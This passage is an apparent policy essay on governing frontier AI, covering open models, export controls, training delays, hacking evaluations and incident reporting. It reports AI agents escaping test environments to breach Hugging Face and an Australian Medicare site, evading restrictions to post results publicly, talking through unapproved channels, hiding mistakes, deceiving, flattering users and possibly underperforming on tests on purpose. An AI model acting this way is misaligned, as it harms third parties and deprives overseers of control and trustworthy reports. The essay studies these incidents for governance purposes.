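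The disagreement is partly about whether to accept a concentrated industry to avoid a catastrophe from a widely available model, or to accept some misuse to limit the power of a few companies. A compromise is possible for most models, since governments could restrict open release only when testing finds dangerous abilities. This fails at the frontier, because the models that would give customers the best alternative to the leading companies are also the most likely to have those abilities.

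### Whether defences adapt in time

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article, Papadatos, calls this overstated and says that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

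During the lag of four to seven months, the best hacking abilities exist only in closed models, and AISI describes this as time in which defenders with access to those models can prepare. That is long enough for a software company to find and fix flaws in its own programs, but short for a hospital that runs old equipment or a water company that needs a budget before it can replace anything.

Fixes for security flaws can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM 5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla can adapt by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and it can do this alone on behalf of every user who installs updates.

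Defence is much harder where nobody can update everyone at once. If an open model helped someone to make a pathogen, the defence would be vaccines, tests and hospital beds, which take far longer to produce than a software patch. The reply that defences adapt is therefore convincing for only some harms. A government that relied on it would need to know, for each ability, whether the defence could be ready before the first open model with that ability.

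### China's draft export controls

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so China's government has more influence over the open frontier than any other. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open releases or academic papers is exempt, and exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, including systems that write and alter malware by themselves. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports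 of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

According to the journalist 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would require a licence for a model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten best. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max meet the parameter threshold, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, qualifies by its ranking. The draft would hardly affect their open versions, because these are already public. ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters, gets no exemption because it is closed.

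The exemption follows from the fact that a licence can't restrict a file that people around the world already have. But, oddly, a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself faces more control than one that has given a similar model to everyone. A government that mainly wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would examine a model most strictly just before its release. The simplified licences might work this way if officials used them to review new open models, but the draft's main purpose is to keep valuable technology in China. The US government has a similar gap. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but does not so far cover open ones.

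China's rules could still matter a good deal for unpublished models, although anyone could go on using K3. Before the draft appeared, Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba and other companies whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If Beijing stopped new open releases, the best open models might come from American companies, and on Raschka's figures these are about three months further behind the frontier than the Chinese ones. Users of open models would then have to wait longer for each new ability, unless an American developer sped up.

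## Whether each new capability generation reopens the window

A more hopeful view of the Collingridge dilemma holds that frontier AI has many early windows, because each capability generation brings new abilities, new risks and a new decision about release. This view starts from the fact that until a developer sells a new model or publishes its weights, it can still retrain, restrict or drop the model without taking away anything customers rely on. Sexton wrote in his May 2026 memo for the US think tank Third Way that "each new generation resets the questions we have to ask" about advancing, protecting and using these systems.

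New questions don't by themselves reopen the window, though. The same memo warns that AI now helps to build its own successors, which leaves policymakers less time to influence the outcome. A new generation reopens the window only if it is easy to change while it is new, and if somebody recognises it as a new generation and is able and willing to change it during that time.

### Models that developers held back

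Several decisions in 2026 suggest that a model is easy to change before its release. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started a programme costing more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Sexton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both limited their most capable hacking models to selected companies and organisations, so that those organisations could fix their security flaws first.

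In September OpenAI went further and scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether because of concerns its own researchers raised during testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

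When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, it restored the model within a week because users protested. Nobody outside the company had built any work around GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody could make the same complaint when OpenAI gave it up. The company lost a product in the autumn when its revenue stopped growing, but it could bear that loss and decide alone.

These decisions delayed particular models but had much less effect on when the abilities reached the market. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a month after the date it had planned for GPT-6.1. Nine weeks after announcing the restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which did modestly better on hacking tests. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 only sixteen days after Mythos Preview, and sceptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Holding back a product, like withholding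 weights, therefore delays access to its abilities only until a competitor catches up.

### What a six-week delay bought

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a more ambitious step. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It did so to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym,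 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Only the pretraining run is delayed, and Anthropic's researchers continue to improve their methods in the meantime, so the run presumably starts in January with a better recipe than it would have had in November.

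Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because launching six weeks late can lose a company customers even if it barely delays when the industry as a whole reaches dangerous abilities. The three-day estimate also leaves out the main reason for the delay, which is to improve security. A company cannot take back weights once they are stolen or published, so six weeks of security work could matter much more than a three-day postponement suggests.

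Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. He would like a law to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

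| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to AI that automates all AI research; about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days, to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, to the same two points | 126 days, to superintelligence |

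The two sets of estimates are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. In both, the gains are modest because researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. In both, the gains also add up when the wait is repeated at every generation. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait gains more than 120 days, because slower research at each stage also delays the stages after it. If each new generation reopens the window, a rule that applies every time will achieve much more than an occasional pause.

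Critics think even a wait repeated for each generation is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would precede the dangerous point. A fourteen-day wait for each would total twelve weeks. Häggström and Lifland both want development to stop, and Lifland would then have the United States seek an international agreement with China. Amodei calls a stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

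### Who gets to decide

Companies made all of these choices and could choose differently next time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They said the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Many of the signatories work for companies that could in theory pause by themselves, so their request is good evidence that pausing alone is harder than it looks.

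Amodei has a more optimistic account of how restraint spreads. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few of these messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the evening of the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Agreeing publicly is easy, though, and it did not commit any of the three to delaying a model.

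Governments may still have some influence over these decisions. Parekh also writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. He mentions this in passing in a newsletter and gives no legal basis for it. If he is right, a government acted on a new generation within weeks, without waiting for a new law. But the models were already on sale, and the restriction on Anthropic was brief.

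### What a new model inherits

A new car model in 1960 had a new engine or body, but it used the same roads, petrol stations and factories as the old one. Its designers could rethink the car but not society's decision to build around cars. Similarly, a new frontier model runs in the same data centres on the same kinds of chip, and the same staff build it with largely the same methods. Investors who have paid for the computers expect the model to earn money.

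A new model also inherits its predecessor's users. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT in August 2025, it reached hundreds of millions of people within days. The car took decades to go from a novelty to something many people could not do without. A new model can skip most of that interval because people are already used to its predecessor and don't have to do anything to switch. Its early window is therefore almost entirely before release, when only the developer and a few invited testers know much about it.

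Each new generation restarts the information problem but leaves most of the control problem in place. Control over the model itself does start afresh, including its training, its safeguards and the decision whether to sell it. But the number of companies able to build frontier models, their dependence on a few chip factories and the size of their customer base carry over.

Abandoning a model may become harder in some ways with each generation. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A developer that abandons a model now may lose both a product and a tool for building the next model. That gives it a reason to keep using a model inside the company even when it decides not to sell it.

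### Eight months of hacking tests

The claim that new generations bring new abilities is the best supported part of the reopening argument. AISI has measured hacking ability since 2023 and has repeatedly had to make its tests harder. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

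Those tasks each test a separate skill. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

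A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development). Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and Cooling Tower in three. According to The Decoder, no other model had ever passed Cooling Tower.

By December AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in about five hours. The median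 cost was $168.

| Month in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

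The results overstate what a criminal could do with the products on sale, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The table also does not measure a rate of growth, since the ranges differ in difficulty. But it shows that within eight months models went from sometimes breaking into a small, poorly protected network to reliably breaking into a hardened one. The testers had not expected this, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

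The series also has a gap in the middle. During one of AISI's own tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was no part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could not resume most evaluation work until the end of September. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration in AI to roughly that summer. AISI, one of the few public bodies able to examine a new generation, was therefore doing less of its most important testing as the need for it grew.

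### Whether progress comes in steps

The reopening argument depends on capability generations being separate events. If capabilities grow a little every week, no week is the natural time to decide anything, and every release can look like a small extension of the one before.

The hacking results look like steps, but a smooth improvement can produce the same pattern. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, that a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and that a single failure ends the attempt:

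| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Between the first row and the last, the model's reliability on each step rises by a tenth, while its chance of success rises about twentyfold. Real attacks are more forgiving because a model can often retry a failed step, but AISI's figures for The Last Ones show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview completed somewhat more steps, 22 on average, but it could finish the attack and did so three times.

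Network defenders need to worry about complete attacks, so a generation in the sense used here can be real even if the underlying progress is smooth. *A Moving Target* (2025), an essay on AI policy, argues that real jumps happen too, such as those from training models to follow instructions and letting them reason for longer. It adds that systems might remain just short of some important ability for many months, until a fairly minor improvement takes them past it. A regulator watching the economic effects of AI would then notice the change only after it had happened.

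It is also hard to say when a new capability generation begins. Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on The Last Ones in a month under the same name. A model's abilities depend on how much its users spend, too. AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A developer that tests a model on a small budget may therefore approve it for release and later find that customers who spend more can do things the tests missed.

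If progress has no natural decision points, a law could create them. One proposal is an "if-then" rule, which takes effect only when a model passes a specified test. *A Moving Target* gives reasons to doubt that this would work yet. A vague condition, such as the judgement of an expert panel, would leave companies unsure whether the rule applied to them. Developers could manipulate a precise condition, for instance by having a model deliberately underperform on the test. Legislators would also get little credit for a law that had no immediate effect.

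Amodei's waiting period has the same difficulty, since it applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid it by making many improvements, each too small to count. In estimating the effects of the 60–90 day wait, Lifland generously assumes that it would apply to every improvement, however small, so a rule that companies could avoid this way would achieve less than estimated. A fixed schedule might be harder to evade. If developers had to submit their best internal model for testing every three months, nobody would have to decide when a new generation had begun.

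### California's law and the models it followed

A clearly marked window is useful only to someone who can act before it closes, and even a fairly quick legislature can take more than a year. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, on 29 September 2024. He signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, fifteen months after the veto.

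| Date | California | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | OpenAI has just released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model |
| December 2024–January 2025 | | OpenAI releases the full o1; DeepSeek releases R1 |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI releases o3 |
| August 2025 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
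| November 2025 | | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro; Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |

Most of these releases were not new generations. By a cautious count, at least two generations arrived between the veto and the day SB 53 took effect: the reasoning models of late 2024 and early 2025, and the later programming agents that could work alone on long tasks. A third, marked by Mythos Preview, arrived three months later. Over the next eight months, AISI's tests moved from The Last Ones to Zero Energy. A second Californian law on the same schedule as SB 53 would have taken almost twice as long.

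Laws aimed at a particular generation of models will therefore tend to arrive after it. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The Act's drafters first concentrated on the uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models that included a training-compute threshold. Developers then turned to longer reasoning. *A Moving Target* argues that SB 1047 would have had similar trouble, because its compute thresholds would not reliably identify today's frontier models.

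If a law applies to every later generation of models, legislators don't have to race to regulate each one. SB 53, which mainly requires transparency and the reporting of serious incidents, was in force before Mythos Preview existed, and its duties didn't depend on anyone foreseeing what such a model could do. But the law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and Sexton notes that California, unlike the EU, gave itself no power to add a model because of its capabilities.

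To use each new window, a government would need an agency that already had the authority to act when a model appeared. Amodei proposes that governments should be able to block both the release and the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving governments this power, but expects their judgements to be disputed whatever the process, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. An agency would have to make those judgements in weeks, while the company that wanted to sell the model held most of the evidence.

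## Whether iterative deployment gives regulators evidence in time

Developers gather much of that evidence by letting people use their models. OpenAI has made this a safety method called iterative deployment. If the method works, it resolves the Collingridge dilemma, because people learn what each system does while it is still easy to change. Regulators could then write rules in response to harms that had already happened, while those harms were still small.

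### The steps and the reasoning behind them

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes iterative deployment. The company first tests a new model, consults outside experts and adjusts the model's behaviour, which took more than six months for GPT-4. It then releases the model, with safeguards, to a limited group of people through its own services or other companies' products that connect to those services, so it can watch for misuse and intervene. It corrects the model and its safeguards, lets more people in, and applies the lessons to the next model. For example, OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of wrong answers to improve GPT-4, which it measured as 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content.

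The reasoning behind iterative deployment resembles Collingridge's distrust of prediction. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, says that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it very difficult to plan in a vacuum. The company wanted to learn from weaker systems first, so that it would not have only one chance to get a powerful one right. It added that a gradual transition would give policymakers time to understand AI and regulate it while the stakes were fairly low. Regulators are therefore meant to benefit from the method, although only the company, its chosen experts and its users take part in it.

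In 2023, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for iterative deployment if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, the method depends on AI improving in continuous steps. The company had once expected a sudden leap, and it held back its early model GPT-2 partly for that reason. In the 2025 post, OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may have to limit some future models to trusted users or secure settings.

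Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history in this post. He argued that the post pushes OpenAI to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If he is right about the burden of proof, iterative deployment is partly circular, because OpenAI would need evidence of danger to withhold a model and would expect to get much of that evidence by releasing it.

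Iterative deployment gives regulators evidence in time only if harms start small, the developer notices them, regulators learn of them, and the developer can reverse the release. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 test these conditions.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering is the clearest success of iterative deployment. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and had concluded by 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The episode lasted about five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

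Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI acknowledged could affect their mental health. The company had made several changes to the model's training, including one that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

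The earlier, smaller steps had failed to catch this. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and so discovered the fault only after everyone had the update. A small trial is a poor way to find harms that people enjoy, because participants' approval looks like success.

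The correction worked because the update was a few days old, the previous version still existed, and the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. Few people could have come to depend on the new version in a weekend, whereas many depended on GPT-4o itself by the time OpenAI withdrew it that August. After the April episode, OpenAI also added tests for flattery and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

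This is good evidence that a developer can learn from use and undo a mistake quickly. It is much weaker evidence about regulators, because none had to act. OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to fix a product that was embarrassing it.

### Whether harms appear small before they appear large

Some harms will be too rare for a limited release to reveal. Suppose a model gives dangerously bad advice once in every million conversations. If 10,000 people try it and have ten conversations each, the chance of even one case is about 10%. If 500 million people then have ten conversations a week, there will be about 5,000 cases every week. The harm would probably go unnoticed until it was widespread. A developer can reduce this risk by widening access in many steps, but each extra step delays the product.

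Harms that come from a model's own persistence are easier to catch early, because one long task can give the model many chances to misbehave. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the company told the model to post its results only in an internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and published them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at such restrictions.

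According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each action can look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks that followed.

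Here the method worked much as intended, on a group of users small enough for OpenAI to supervise. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published its conclusion that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The same day, its security staff connected the company's models to a break-in at another company.

### The Hugging Face breach

That break-in had happened during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the protections it had just described in its post on long-running models were switched off.

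Testing a model that can attack computers can itself expose the outside world to harm, although iterative deployment treats testing as the safe stage in which a developer learns about a model before the public uses it. Limiting who may use the model afterwards doesn't prevent harm during testing. Government testers have the same problem, as AISI found when agents in one of its own tests acted against real people.

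The breach had smaller precursors, and people inside OpenAI saw some of them. In late May an internal team noticed an agent communicating with others through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents' activity caused an outage. But the leaders handling that incident did not know about the unapproved channel or understand how much the agents were communicating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. Within days, agents found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

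The harm first appeared in small form, about six weeks early, and someone noticed it, but that knowledge did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

The remedy may not have been expensive. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented many of OpenAI's incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, partly agreed, telling Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient controls but also that its models had improved faster than it expected. If the experts are right, the early window for adopting these precautions was open throughout, and OpenAI missed it because it didn't act on what it knew.

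### The Medicare breach and the wiki

Australia's government had to wait much longer for its evidence. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information. The agent did not have the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

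*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes what happened next, based on documents that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the main cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker (2026) reported the announcement in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

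Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune on a third incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

| Incident in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's discovery | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 10 July | Early signs in late May; breach on 19–20 July | By 21 July, after Hugging Face had detected it | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
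| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September, by the government |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before disclosure | Not known | Early September, by Reuters |

About 92 days passed between the Medicare breach and the day the prime minister's office heard of it. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the remaining nine passed inside the Australian government. Throughout that time, the website still had the weakness the agent had exploited, so anyone else who found it could have used it. Some of the delay was avoidable even without better technology, because OpenAI could have told the agency in August and the agency could have checked its inbox sooner.

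OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which said that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident.

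Defenders of iterative deployment could point out that a breach that did fairly little damage led the government to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. But any law would come into force at least half a year after the breach, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The evidence arrived in time to shape rules for later models, but too late to affect how OpenAI tested the ones then in development.

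It is less clear what officials in the United States knew. Two days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had notified the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cyber security. The FBI declined to comment.

### What the law requires developers to report

Reporting laws are meant to keep regulators from depending on a company's goodwill or a journalist's sources. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, their supervisor within the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which companies including OpenAI have signed to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according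 to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. Reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, and the public does not see them.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using models internally. This is useful because the breaches of June and July 2026 both happened before any public release.

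Iterative deployment depends on learning from harms while they are small, but these laws mainly require reports of harms that are already large. In California an incident generally has to involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and would probably not qualify. The Hugging Face breach is a harder case, because OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, and lawyers could argue about whether that included evading controls. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating that breach.

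The wiki falls into a similar gap in Europe. The agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a site that nobody was using, which caused no clear security breach and no measurable harm. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment and so had not followed its procedure for security incidents. The Next Web accepts that the European code doesn't clearly cover such cases. Yet agents organising themselves unobserved are an early sign that a regulator would want to hear about before a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

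Deadlines also do nothing about harms that the developer hasn't noticed. If the EU's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had owed the report to Australia, it would have had to write by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 59 days after the breach, and OpenAI didn't know about the breach for nearly all of that time. A limit that runs from awareness may even give developers a reason not to look very hard. To shorten the time before a developer notices a harm, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents and search their records, as OpenAI did only after the Hugging Face breach.

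OpenAI has since written its own rules for reporting smaller failures. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports of misbehaviour, including models that hid their mistakes and models that uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. OpenAI wrote that it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, which would make it nearly a year old.

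The framework covers the kind of small failure that the laws leave out, and it lets overruled employees appeal to senior managers. But it is voluntary, and complex cases that involve third parties go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin report no fixed deadline. The Medicare breach would presumably have gone on that track, so OpenAI's commitment is weakest in the cases where outsiders most need to know quickly. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, which would help if it did so routinely.

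One objection to requiring reports of small failures is that regulators would receive more than they could handle, since OpenAI had billions of runs to search. The aviation industry tracks its small failures, but aircraft are highly standardised, while AI developers don't yet have even a shared way to classify failures. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Any legal duty to report failures that cause no harm would probably require such criteria first.

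### What reversal can't undo

Even when a developer can withdraw a model, it can't always undo what the model has done. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Those steps protected against further attacks but could not reverse the exposure of the data that the agents had copied.

The long-running model that published its results on a public website is a harmless example of how withdrawal can come too late. The results included a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors in the same challenge had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also used the method and credited the post. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a way to attack a power grid. Once a developer has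 published a model's weights, it cannot reverse the release at all. OpenAI can practise iterative deployment as it describes it only because it keeps control of the models it lets people use.

### Google DeepMind's case for acting before the evidence

With iterative deployment, a developer can observe an ordinary fault and then mitigate it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind does not think this is viable for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because the first clear observation might be the disaster itself. Developers therefore have to prepare their defences before they have clear evidence that a model has the dangerous ability, which exposes them to the evidence dilemma.

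DeepMind gives priority to risks where it can already foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and defers more speculative ones, including new risks that might come with superintelligence. This makes sense if capabilities improve without large, sudden jumps, which DeepMind assumes is the case when developers increase computing power and other inputs gradually. A risk that is speculative today should then become foreseeable before it becomes real. Developers who wait will also know more about the system they have to defend against, while early work on a very distant risk could easily be wasted on the wrong kind of system.

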